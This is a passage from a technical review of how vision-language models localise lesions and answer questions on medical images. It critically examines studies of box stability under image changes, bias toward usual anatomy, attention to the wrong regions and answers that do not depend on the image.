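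Even this small gap may be unrelated to rarity, because Li and colleagues did not match the two collections for the size, contrast, number or position of the lesions. Size alone could produce the gap. If every altered view moves the box 15 pixels to the right and 15 down, a box 120 pixels wide scores 0.85 and one 60 pixels wide scores 0.76, although the model is equally unstable in both cases. Position also matters, since 124 of the 293 BTD images show pituitary tumours, which grow in or near a small gland at the base of the brain. A model that tended to place its boxes there would appear stable and often be correct.

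Instability is also common on brain tumours that radiologists see regularly. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (August 2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, tested four models on scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, an aggressive cancer that starts in the brain, and half had metastases, which spread there from elsewhere. Laboratory tests confirmed every diagnosis. The models received a whole stack of slices instead of a single image and had to choose between the two diagnoses or answer "unsure", list the slices that showed the lesion and state which side of the brain it was on.

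The researchers then reversed the order of the slices. This does not mirror any image, so a lesion on the left stays on the left. The table shows how often the reported side changed on T2 scans, a type of MRI that makes water-rich tissue look bright.

| Model | Any change of side (%) | Left and right swapped (%) | Changed to "cannot determine" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
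| GPT-5.4 | 28.4 | 20.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 65.9 | 11.4 | 54.5 |

The remaining changes include shifts to "bilateral" (both sides). GPT-5.4 swapped left and right in about one patient in five. MedGemma, the only medical model, mostly withdrew its answer instead of swapping sides. Its percentages are consistent with a total of only 44 patients, apparently because it often gave no side initially.

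Khoramfar and colleagues measured whether the side changed but not whether it was correct. They report no control in which they submitted the same stack twice. They set the sampling temperature to zero, which reduces random variation, but commercial models can still answer identical requests slightly differently. Some of the changes may therefore have occurred even without the reversal.

These changes may also not be perceptual. The reversal left every slice identical, so the change probably arose when the model combined information across slices. MedGemma also changed its diagnosis on 67.8 per cent of T2 scans when the prompt named metastasis before glioblastoma, although the images and their order were the same.

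How much a box moves also depends on the kind of alteration. Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*, using photographs of faces and pictures of words. In one task, they showed a model a face with boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth and asked it to mark the same features on an altered copy. Some copies had blur, noise or other pixel-level changes. For the others, an image generator had restyled the whole picture but kept its layout. The scores are mean IoU in per cent.

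| | Original face | Pixel-level changes | Restyled face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90.6 | 90.2 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.7 | 99.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.6 | 97.4 | 25.9 |
| People | 95.7 | 93.2 | 81.9 |

Pixel-level changes hardly mattered, but most of the models failed when images were restyled, while people still did well. The smallest Qwen model handled restyled faces best, so larger size did not make the models more stable.

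The near-perfect scores on the original faces may not show that the models can find features in a new picture. The features stayed in the same place, so a model could succeed by copying the coordinates from the example. Copying might also explain the smallest model's good result.

Pixel-level changes can do much more damage on medical images. Cui and colleagues tested fine-tuned medical models and found that random noise lowered localisation accuracy by 32.6 percentage points. Their alterations were stronger than DDL's, and they measured whether boxes were correct, not how far they moved. Both studies suggest that DDL's small rotations and shifts cannot predict how a model will handle a large change in appearance, such as images from an unfamiliar scanner. A box may stay in place under every small change to an unfamiliar scan because the model misreads all the versions in the same way.

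### Moving answers and wrong answers

The evidence for the third premise is stronger, at least in large models. On NOVA, the correlation between reliability and IoU rises from 0.096 in the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.535 in the 72-billion-parameter model. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with reliability accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in IoU in the smallest model and 29 per cent in the largest, so most of the variation remains unexplained even in the largest model.

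Li and colleagues write that small models "align on hard cases" and large ones on all tasks. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the claim is based on a correlation that is statistically significant but too weak to be useful. On common tumours, the correlations for the two smallest models are indistinguishable from zero. A user of those models would learn almost nothing about a box's accuracy from its score.

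The scores are also far too high to serve as estimates of IoU. On NOVA, the 72-billion-parameter model has an average score of 0.68 and an average IoU of 0.36, a difference of 0.32. The average absolute gap between score and IoU for individual boxes is only slightly larger, at 0.34, so nearly all the error comes from scores that are too high.

Comparing models weakens the premise further. The smallest model has the steadiest boxes on NOVA, with a mean score of 0.747, but the lowest mean IoU, so instability can hardly be the main reason it does worse than the larger models.

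Studies of visual question answering also link instability with error. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 altered versions of each everyday image, mostly with small shifts, crops, rotations and changes of scale. Across five open models, at least one alteration changed the answer for between 23 and 52 per cent of images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7 per cent of the questions in one collection correctly. Visual changes never altered its answer on 71 per cent of the questions, and it answered 88 per cent of those correctly.

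These figures imply that the model was right on only about 56 per cent of the questions with unstable answers, so instability was a useful warning. But a check for changing answers would have missed the roughly 40 per cent of all mistakes that were in stable answers.

The brain MRI results from Khoramfar and colleagues show a similar pattern. When they reversed the T2 slices, GPT-5.4 changed 3 of its 47 correct diagnoses (6 per cent) and 10 of the 43 that had been wrong or "unsure" (23 per cent). Across all four models and both types of scan, incorrect or unsure diagnoses changed at a higher rate than correct ones in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions were Qwen3-VL and MedGemma on the non-T2 scans, which were taken after an injection of contrast agent.

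Although the diagnoses changed, the slices that the models listed as showing the lesion matched the experts' selection about as well after the reversal as before. For GPT-5.4 on T2 scans, the average IoU between the model's list of slices and the experts' was 0.77 before and 0.79 after. This suggests that a model's diagnosis can be unstable while the location it gives remains stable, although an average can hide changes in individual patients.

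Two other results suggest that altering images provides modest information about errors. *UniVRSE* (2025) describes a method for detecting false answers to questions about medical images. With a small version of MedGemma, adding mild image changes raised the method's AUC from 74.4 to 76.3 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) reports that, on everyday photographs, a separate model trained to estimate uncertainty was better than a consistency check at ranking correct boxes above incorrect ones.

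### A common cause

Instability and error may go together because both result from weak visual features. If the vision encoder barely detects a faint lesion, the model may score several places in the image almost equally. A small alteration can then change which place scores highest, and most of the candidates are wrong. In that case, instability is a symptom of the weak features, and removing it would leave the model with one fixed guess that might still be wrong.

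Rosenfeld and colleagues provide evidence from everyday images for a common cause. An answer's stability under visual changes correlated at 0.76 with the model's confidence in it. Questions whose answers changed when the image was altered also tended to get different answers when reworded. When they accounted for confidence, only about a quarter of that link remained. The simplest explanation is that when a question is hard for the model, its answer is fragile in several ways.

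They used the stability of small open models to predict which questions Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly. At 92 per cent precision, this identified 40 per cent of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21 per cent using Gemini's own confidence. Since instability in a small model cannot cause a mistake in Gemini, both must reflect something about the question or the image.

Lesion size is another possible common cause, though only for boxes. Accuracy and reliability scores both depend on IoU, which falls more for small boxes than for large ones given the same displacement, so small lesions will tend to score low on both. Li and colleagues do not report correlations for lesions of similar size, so part of their 0.535 correlation may come from this effect.

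### Steadier boxes and better boxes

Testing the fourth premise means changing how stable the boxes are and measuring how their accuracy responds. Li and colleagues' closest test compares two ways of getting eight answers per image. The first runs the model eight times on the same image, with random sampling at temperature 1. The second runs it on the original image and seven altered views. Both use the optimised prompt and average the box coordinates. The table gives mAP on NOVA in per cent.

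| Parameters | Random text, IoU 0.25 | Altered views, IoU 0.25 | Random text, IoU 0.5 | Altered views, IoU 0.5 | Random text, IoU 0.75 | Altered views, IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 27.4 | 31.9 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 billion | 32.1 | 37.0 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 41.6 | 44.5 | 21.4 | 21.8 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 72 billion | 45.7 | 48.7 | 26.0 | 27.3 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

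Altered views did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, all except the smallest model's at the two stricter thresholds. When the average gave more weight to boxes close to the original one, the smallest model did better with altered views at every threshold, but the 32-billion-parameter model did worse with them at the 0.5 threshold (20.8 per cent against 22.4).

Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy is more closely tied to perceptual stability than to variation in the text. Their comparison does not establish this, because it measures the accuracy of the averaged boxes, not whether boxes that vary more are more often wrong. They do not report a correlation between the spread of the randomly sampled boxes and IoU. Random sampling can also make individual answers worse, since the model sometimes picks an unlikely digit.

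The effect of the altered views on their own is also unclear, because the published results for altered views with the plain prompt are probably a copying error. They are identical to the results with the optimised prompt and contradict the percentage changes printed beside them. With the plain prompt, averaging eight random answers gave the largest model an mAP of 22.9 per cent at a threshold of 0.5, slightly below the 24.5 per cent from a single run.

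The complete DDL method raises accuracy on NOVA, but that gain is weak evidence that steadier boxes are better. The gain includes the effect of the optimised prompt. In the published algorithm, DDL also returns the boxes from the original image with reliability scores attached, so the boxes are no steadier than before. The scores can raise mAP by ranking better boxes first.

If the views differ at random, the expected squared error of a box edge is the square of its average displacement plus its variance across views. Averaging the predicted edges can reduce the variance but not the average displacement. If the model's answers for the left edge have a standard deviation of 20 pixels, averaging can therefore lower the expected squared error by at most 400 square pixels.

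| Average answer | Typical error, one view | Typical error, average of eight views |
|---|---|---|
| 305 | 21 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 340 | 45 pixels | 41 pixels |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, calculated on the assumption that the views vary independently. The model is equally unstable in both rows, but averaging removes most of the error in one and very little in the other. Researchers would need to separate these two components for every box to measure how much of the misplacement on NOVA comes from instability, but Li and colleagues do not publish that breakdown.

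Averaging also fails if the model marks different things in different views. If it marks a spot on the left of the brain in half of the views and one on the right in the other half, the average box lies in the middle, where the model marked nothing.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

A decisive experiment would have to vary stability, visibility and rarity separately. Researchers could insert artificial lesions of chosen size and contrast at exact, known positions in healthy brain scans.

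Researchers would first vary the lesion's contrast while keeping everything else the same. If weak visual features cause both the instability and the misplaced boxes, boxes should become steadier and more accurate together as the lesion becomes easier to see. Researchers would then vary stability at a fixed contrast, for example by adding a little random noise inside the vision encoder or by averaging its output over several slightly shifted copies of the image. If instability itself misplaces boxes, accuracy should change even though the lesion is no easier to see. If instability is only a symptom, steadier boxes should be wrong about as often as before.

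To test the effect of rarity, researchers would compare matched lesions from common and rare conditions, using a model whose training data is known. They would also need to run the unaltered image several times as a control and ask radiologists to mark the same altered slices. Li and colleagues tested only one model family, so the experiment should include others.

Finally, the researchers would erase the lesion and leave the rest of the scan unchanged. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) applies this test to models' answers and reports that they persist. Khoramfar and colleagues ran a similar test, removing every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. On contrast-enhanced scans, Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose one of the two diagnoses for 59 per cent of patients and MedGemma for 76 per cent, although both models could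 have answered "unsure". A neuroradiologist examined 30 of the reduced stacks and judged that none contained enough evidence for a diagnosis.

The same test would help show what a box is based on. A box that disappears with the lesion was probably based on the lesion. If it stays in the same place with the same high reliability score, its stability came from something else in the image or from the model's biases.

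## Localisation errors that stay the same when the image is varied

A box with a high reliability score can still be wrong, because the model may put it where findings usually occur or give nearly the same answer for every image. A wrong prediction that stays the same when the image is slightly altered is a stable error.

Weak perception can cause stable errors as well as unstable ones. In situs inversus, which affects about 1 person in 10,000, the internal organs are mirrored and the heart points to the right. Suppose a model extracts only weak evidence from such a patient's X-ray, favouring the right by 100 to 1. If its answer also reflects the rarity of the condition, the left remains about 100 times as likely. A little noise might change the evidence to 50 to 1 or 200 to 1, but the answer would still be "left". Noise in weak evidence changes the answer only when the model gives the alternatives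 similar prior probabilities.

Researchers have linked wrong answers to expected anatomy, attention on irrelevant parts of the image and clues in the text. Most measured how often models were wrong, not whether they repeated the same wrong answer when the image changed, so the evidence on stability is uneven.

### Expected anatomy

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 VLMs on AdversarialAnatomyBench, a benchmark with 100 images of rare anatomical variants and 100 of usual anatomy. The images include X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and photographs. The same 34 questions apply to both groups and need little medical knowledge. They include which side of the body the tip of the heart is on, how many kidneys a scan shows, and which finger is longest on a hand with macrodactyly (an abnormally enlarged finger).

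| | Correct on usual anatomy (%) | Correct on rare variants (%) | Usual-anatomy answer given for rare variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91 | 83 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 44 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67 | 41 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 40 | 50 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 70 | 33 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 26 | 69 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 78 | 26 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87 | 18 | 76 |
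| Average of all 25 models | 71 | 28 | 59 |

The scores on usual anatomy probably overstate how well the models read images, because a model that ignored every image and always gave the textbook answer would score 100 on usual anatomy and 0 on the variants. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite comes close to this pattern, with the second-highest score of the 25 models on usual anatomy and the second-lowest on the variants.

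Depending on the model, between 41 and 95 per cent of the errors on rare variants matched usual anatomy. Some of these matches were inevitable, because the only wrong answer to a left-or-right question about a mirrored heart is the usual side. The counting questions are more informative. For hands or feet with extra digits, where the correct count is unambiguous, the models answered "five" in 74 per cent of cases. For a single fused (horseshoe) kidney, they answered "two" in 96 per cent of cases, although this count is partly a matter of definition because a horseshoe kidney consists of two kidneys joined at their lower ends.

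Mayer and colleagues measured error directly but stability only indirectly. They ran three models five times each and repeated the test with lower resolution, lower contrast and added noise, at three strengths. The gap between the two groups remained every time. These are group averages, so a model could score 40 per cent in every run while getting different images right. The kidney counts are better evidence of stable answers, because models that answer "two" in 96 per cent of cases can rarely change their answer between runs.

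Changing the prompt helped only a little. Mentioning the possibility of rare anatomy raised accuracy on the variants by 4 to 14 percentage points in seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 in the other, GLM-4.5V. Asking the model to describe the image first, reconsider its answer or reason in German did not close the gap, and neither did showing it one typical and one atypical example.

Accuracy on the variants varied by only 1 to 4 points between the low, medium and high reasoning settings of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Model size also made little difference, with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scoring 25.0 per cent and the 235-billion-parameter version 25.9. When leading models could answer "Unsure", they did so for only 2.5 per cent of the variants.

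A misleading prompt had a much larger effect. Mayer and colleagues told three models that the image probably showed unusual anatomy, suggested an unusual answer and asked them to give a different one only if they had direct visual evidence. The suggested answer was wrong for images of usual anatomy, and GPT-5's accuracy on them fell from 80 to 42 per cent. Its accuracy on the rare variants rose from 44 to 95 per cent, but this is weak evidence of what it perceived because the prompt had suggested the correct answer. A model may therefore keep the same answer when the image is varied but change it when the prompt suggests another.

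In the experiment closest to localisation, Mayer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B to draw a box around every organ or structure that the counting questions were about. Gemini drew the right number of boxes on 84 per cent of the usual images and 10 per cent of the variants. Qwen3-VL did so on 58 and 18 per cent. Only the number of boxes was scored, so a model could pass with every box in the wrong place.

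They interpret the remaining gap as a sign that the errors arise before the model puts its answer into words. This does not follow, because both models write their boxes as text, and an expectation in the language model could affect the boxes as easily as a written count. The number of boxes matched the model's written count in only 62 per cent of cases for Gemini and 46 per cent for Qwen3-VL, so many answers changed with the format of the request even though the image was the same.

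Mayer and colleagues caution that their results do not directly show worse performance on clinical tasks. In a small follow-up, they used 70 of the images in questions about clinical decisions, such as whether one resuscitation team is enough for a delivery when the ultrasound shows twins or triplets. The pattern reversed, and GPT-5 was right in 89 per cent of the unusual cases and 23 per cent of the usual ones. The models tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for unusual anatomy whether or not they had recognised it.

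The researchers call this follow-up preliminary, because they had little information about the patients and the results may depend on the wording. They still advise against using VLMs for diagnosis without testing them on unusual anatomy. The benchmark also does not show how models handle rare diseases, since a person with a horseshoe kidney may be healthy.

### Attention to irrelevant regions

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the medical knowledge to work out what to look for. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a failure of semantic grounding. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, here means a VLM that writes text.) A model may also know what to look for but use information from the wrong part of the image, which the paper calls a failure of visual grounding.

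Their evaluation set, VGMED, is meant to isolate visual grounding with questions that need very little medical knowledge. Each question names a structure and asks whether it is present or what it looks like. A question might ask whether a lesion is bright or dark, but not which disease caused it. GPT-4 wrote the questions about appearance, and three doctors helped design and check the set. The team dropped any sample that scored below 3 out of 5 for clinical relevance, focus on the marked region or freedom from diagnostic reasoning. VGMED has about 28,000 questions on 13,962 image-box pairs, drawn from 44 public datasets, including several of brain MRI.

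Liu and colleagues examined a model's attention weights to find out which part of the image it used. These weights determine how much each image patch contributes when the language model processes the question. Their simplest measure is the attention ratio, which is the share of attention inside the marked box divided by the share of the image the box covers. If a box covers 20 of 400 patches, or 5 per cent, and receives 15 per cent of the attention, the ratio is 3. Attention spread evenly over the image would give a ratio of 1.

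The ratio ignores how the attention is distributed inside the box, so they added the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ m ln(m / a), summed over the patches in the box.

Here a is a patch's share of the total attention, and m is its share of the box, which is 1/20 in this example. Lower values of D are better. If the 15 per cent is spread evenly over the box, D is 1.90. If half of the box's patches receive 14 of the 15 per cent, D rises to 2.59, although the attention ratio is still 3. A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetrical version of D with an upper limit.

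The eight medical models were LLaVA-Med, LLaVA-Tri, MedRegA, two sizes each of HuatuoGPT-Vision and VILA-M3, and a version of HuatuoGPT-Vision with BiomedCLIP as its image encoder. All eight matched the marked regions less closely on medical images than on COCO photographs, by all three measures and in most layers. General models had the same weakness, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is from the family that Li and colleagues used in their stability tests.

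Liu and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to the medical domain, but they drew the photographs at random and did not match the objects to the medical structures for contrast or size. Size alone is unlikely to explain the result, because smaller boxes would tend to raise both the KL divergence and the attention ratio, and the medical images had a higher divergence but a lower ratio. Low contrast could explain it. If so, faint objects in photographs might cause the same failure.

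VGRefine is meant to correct these errors by changing the model's attention while it runs, without any training. Attention is computed by many parallel units called heads. VGRefine takes the 20 heads whose attention best matched the marked objects in COCO photographs, averages their attention on the new image and keeps the half of the image patches that receive the most. In one layer of the language model, it then stops the question tokens from attending to the other half.

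The correction raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-Vision on four sets of medical questions from 65.3 to 68.4 per cent. The largest gain was on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, where accuracy rose from 60.7 to 67.6 per cent. On SLAKE, it rose only from 76.5 to 76.9 per cent. On the MRI questions in a separate benchmark, OmniMedVQA, it rose from 67.7 to 72.0 per cent.

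Liu and colleagues argue that such gains would occur only if visual grounding were a limiting factor. Their results give some reason to doubt this, since blocking anything from 30 to 90 per cent of the patches gave averages within 0.4 points of each other. If the gain depended on keeping exactly the right region, the amount blocked should matter more. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches would test whether the choice of region matters.

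The study measured where attention fell but not whether it stayed there when the image changed, and it did not score any boxes. Attention to a region does not prove that the answer depends on it. A direct test is to change the region and see whether the answer changes.

### Answers that do not need the image

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on eight systems. The test kept each yes-or-no question the same but replaced the patient's X-ray with another patient's. A correct answer should change if only one of the two patients has the finding, and otherwise stay the same.

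They also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. As a control, they blacked out a region of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirrored position on the other side of the chest. The table shows what percentage of each system's correct answers changed.

| System | Other patient, same right answer | Other patient, opposite right answer | Marked finding blacked out | Other region blacked out |
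|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | – | – |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (no text) | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

The table leaves out Mistral's results for the blacked-out regions because they are based on only 25 answers. The other two systems received only text and served as controls.

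Unlike most work on stable errors, this study measured stability directly, but it tested answers rather than bounding boxes. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, so its answers were stable but contained no information about the patient. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so its changes did not depend on the finding. Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen3-VL used the image, but when a new X-ray reversed the right answer, each kept about half of the answers it had initially got right.

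Blacking out the finding changed only a third of MedGemma's correct answers and fewer of the other VLMs'. For Qwen3-VL, it changed hardly more answers than blacking out an unrelated region. For lung opacity, blacking out the finding changed at most 4 per cent of answers from any system that used the image.

Some of these unchanged answers are defensible, because the test hid only one box even if a finding had several, and other parts of an X-ray can contain clues to a disease. The RAD-DINO classifier received no text, and its answers followed the finding best when the patient changed, yet it kept 94 per cent of its correct answers when the marked region was blacked out. An answer that stays the same in this test does not depend on the marked region, but it may still depend on the rest of the image.

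When Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen3-VL were given random noise or a photograph of a cat instead of an X-ray, they either declined to answer or answered "no" to every question about a finding. They could therefore detect that there was no X-ray, but they often still reported a finding when only the finding was hidden, so a test that removes the whole X-ray would miss this kind of error.

Accuracy alone can also hide the problem. A text-only version of MedGemma answered 55.3 per cent of all questions correctly, more than either LLaVA-Med or Mistral. It scored 91.8 per cent on the 452 questions about findings that were always present, mainly because it nearly always answered "yes".

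To remove this advantage, Lotfinia and colleagues took the questions that require the image and averaged each system's accuracy on the "yes" and "no" cases. By this measure, the best VLM, Gemma, beat the text-only model by 10.4 points. In a separate test on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 per cent.

Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) provide a similar text-only baseline for brain MRI in *NeuroQA*, a benchmark that pairs 56,953 questions with complete three-dimensional scans. They generated the questions from 203 templates, then removed or rebalanced those with predictable answers. This cut text-only accuracy from over 80 per cent to 44.6 per cent, against 39.5 per cent for random choice. On 3D-RAD, a benchmark of chest CT scans, they found a text-only accuracy of 68.6 per cent, against 45.1 per cent for random choice.

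On NeuroQA's public test questions with fixed options, always choosing the most common answer for each template gives a text-only floor of 49.4 per cent. The best VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 47.5 per cent. A score below the floor cannot establish that a model used the scans. It also does not show that Gemini answered from the text, because Gemini, unlike the baseline, had no information about which answers were most common. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also propose withholding the image and checking whether the model's accuracy falls towards chance.

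Two trainee doctors, one in radiology and one in neurosurgery, averaged 48.9 per cent on 90 of these questions, about the same as the text-only floor. Many of the correct answers come from software measurements of brain volume or from clinical tests, which a person cannot read off a scan by eye. Even on 11 questions about where a finding was, one trainee answered three correctly and the other six. A low score on NeuroQA is therefore weak evidence of poor perception. The benchmark also does not measure stability, so it cannot show whether a model would repeat its wrong answers on altered scans.

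### Where the information is lost

When a model misses a lesion, its vision encoder may have failed to capture the lesion, or a later stage may have failed to use what the encoder captured. Researchers can test the encoder separately by freezing it and training a small network, called a probe, to read a particular fact from its output.

In *Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?*, Akash and colleagues (August 2026) used probes to test what encoders capture about organ position. They cut the organs out of abdominal CT slices, resized the pieces to the same dimensions and shuffled them. A probe then had to return each organ to its place on a grid.

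A simple probe using only a summary vector from a frozen BiomedCLIP encoder got the whole arrangement right in 0.7 per cent of cases. A transformer probe using all of the same encoder's patch vectors got it right in 67.8 per cent, so the encoder had captured information that the simple probe missed.

The first figure understates how well the simple probe did, because one misplaced organ makes the whole arrangement count as wrong. The probe placed the liver correctly 57 per cent of the time, but never the oesophagus. Akash and colleagues attribute the improvement to the information that summarising discards. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the better probe was also a more powerful kind of network. A convolutional network trained on the task itself also reached 64.7 per cent with a summary vector, so such a vector can hold the necessary information.

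The result affects how to interpret another of Mayer and colleagues' experiments, in which the encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B often gave typical and atypical anatomy similar vectors. They had averaged all the patch vectors of each image, which they warn can dilute a small abnormality. The encoder may therefore register the difference more clearly than the averaged vectors suggest, and a better readout might detect it.

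A probe can also recover an organ's position in this test without detecting where it lies in the patient. Each piece shows only the organ, without its surroundings, so the probe can identify a liver and predict its usual position. If a patient's organs were mirrored, the probe would presumably still place the liver on the usual side.

A second CT collection supports this interpretation. Without retraining, the better BiomedCLIP probe scored 25.7 per cent on it, down from 67.8 per cent on the first. Probes for whether one organ was to the left or right of another mostly scored above 95 per cent on the first collection but between 49 and 70 per cent on the second, where chance is 50 per cent. Akash and colleagues write that judgements of distance and organ size held up, but both were near chance in their detailed results.

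The decline may not be entirely due to models recalling usual anatomy. When asked which way up a slice was, several systems scored about 9 per cent on the second collection, where chance would give 20 per cent. Scores this low suggest a systematic mismatch, such as a different convention for storing the slices, which would by itself move every organ away from its expected place.

Akash and colleagues also asked four complete VLMs the left-or-right question: LLaVA-1.5-7B, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and MedGemma-4B. All scored between 49.5 and 50.1 per cent. The test included each slice in its original and mirrored form, so a model that always gave the same answer would score exactly 50 per cent. MedGemma and the larger Qwen2-VL scored 50.0 per cent in all three runs, which suggests that each always gave the same answer, even when the image was mirrored.

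The study does not show that the encoders capture the positions and the language models lose them, because the probed encoders were not the ones inside these VLMs. The probes were also trained on labelled examples of the same task, while the VLMs answered without any. To find where the positions are lost, researchers would have to probe one VLM at several stages, including its encoder, its connector and the layers of its language model, using the same images throughout.

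The VGRefine correction gives more direct evidence about a complete model, because it raised accuracy by about 3 points without changing the vision encoder's output. The image vectors must therefore have contained some useful information that the language model had not used well. Liu and colleagues also found that replacing HuatuoGPT-Vision's encoder with BiomedCLIP did not fix its attention to the wrong regions. Both results suggest that information is lost after the encoder, but they concern answers and attention, not boxes. If the encoder does not capture a faint lesion, correcting the language model's attention cannot recover it.

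## Effects of misplaced boxes on answers and confidence

A radiologist can ignore a box misplaced on an eye socket. A misplaced box does more damage when another step relies on it, such as when software crops the image to the box and the model answers a question from the crop. Most of the evidence on these effects concerns answers to test questions, not patients, and little of it concerns rare brain diseases.

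### Answering from a crop

*Auditing Frontier Vision-Language Models for Trustworthy Medical VQA* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this two-step method on five general VLMs. The study appears to be another version of *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, with a different set of models. Each model drew boxes around 418 organs and findings in SLAKE images. In a separate test, the models answered 1,061 SLAKE questions from the whole image, from a crop to their own box, and with crops to the true boxes. The last three columns show the percentage of correct answers to closed questions, which need only a yes, a no or a single word.

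| Model | Mean IoU | Boxes with IoU of 0.5 or more (%) | Whole image | Own box | True box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 17.7 | 44.3 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.13 | 4.3 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 7.9 | 64.1 | 25.7 | 68.7 |
| o3 | 0.16 | 9.1 | 67.2 | 50.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.23 | 19.1 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 71.2 |

Gemini did no better than a box placed in the centre of every image (0.10). Qwen2.5-VL did clearly better but still missed the 0.5 threshold four times out of five.

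Chen and colleagues report that models often confused left and right on chest X-rays, which by convention show the patient's right side on the left of the image. The models also repeatedly drew very large boxes around small targets, sometimes covering the whole organ.

These errors affect the second step differently. If the crop shows the wrong lung, the lesion is missing and the model can only guess, whereas an oversized crop still contains the lesion. A box 240 pixels wide around a lesion 60 pixels wide has an IoU of only 0.06, even though it includes everything needed to answer. IoU is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a box will harm the answer.

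### Unreadable boxes

Some of the harm in this experiment came from failures to extract coordinates rather than from misplaced boxes. A program searched each reply for four coordinates, and when it found none, it recorded a box with all four set to zero, which left nothing to crop.

On VQA-RAD, a second set of 451 questions, the program could not read 98.9 per cent of Gemini's boxes, and Gemini's accuracy on closed questions fell from 39.9 per cent to exactly zero. Random yes-or-no answers would have scored higher. The program could not read 70.3 per cent of GPT-5's boxes, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 67.6 to 19.3 per cent.

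Unreadable boxes could explain almost all of GPT-5's drop in accuracy, leaving very little for misplaced boxes to explain. If every unreadable box led to a wrong answer and the model answered the remaining 29.7 per cent of questions as well as before, its accuracy would be 0.297 × 67.6, or 20.1 per cent, close to the actual 19.3. For open questions, which need a descriptive answer, the same calculation gives 12.3 per cent, exactly the reported score. Both results assume that the failures were spread evenly over the questions.

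The Qwen2.5-VL results are better evidence that the boxes themselves do harm, because only 0.2 per cent of the model's boxes were unreadable. Its accuracy on closed questions in VQA-RAD fell from 70.6 to 65.9 per cent, and its score on open questions fell from 41.9 to 33.5. Part of the loss may come from cropping out the surroundings, which can matter even when the crop is in the right place.

Chen and colleagues write that the two-step method made every model worse, although o3's score on open VQA-RAD questions rose from 36.1 to 37.4. They also note that models with a lower IoU tended to lose more accuracy. They treat this as an observation rather than a tested cause, because there were only five models and GPT-5 was an outlier.

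Unreadable replies do not explain the low localisation scores. When the models only had to draw a box, Gemini gave unreadable replies for 14.6 per cent of the examples, and the other models did so for at most 0.5 per cent. Leaving out Gemini's unreadable replies raised its mean IoU only from 0.09 to 0.11.

### Answers with the correct region

When given true boxes, all five models were 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points more accurate on closed SLAKE questions than when given the whole image. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that poor localisation, not the two-step method, causes the damage.

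True boxes and the models' own boxes differ in more than position. A true box is always readable, while a model's own may not be. The researchers also used true boxes only for the 62 per cent of questions about an organ, abnormality, position or size, and showed the whole image for the rest. With the models' own boxes, they seem to have cropped the image for every question, even one about the type of scan. A true box may also hint at the answer, because annotators draw boxes only around things that are there.

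*Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) kept the correct region fixed and varied how it was shown to the model. Each of the 2,494 questions comes with a mask, an exact outline of the relevant region that experts had drawn for an existing dataset. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-5.6's accuracy changed when the region was shown in another way instead of as a coloured overlay of the mask.

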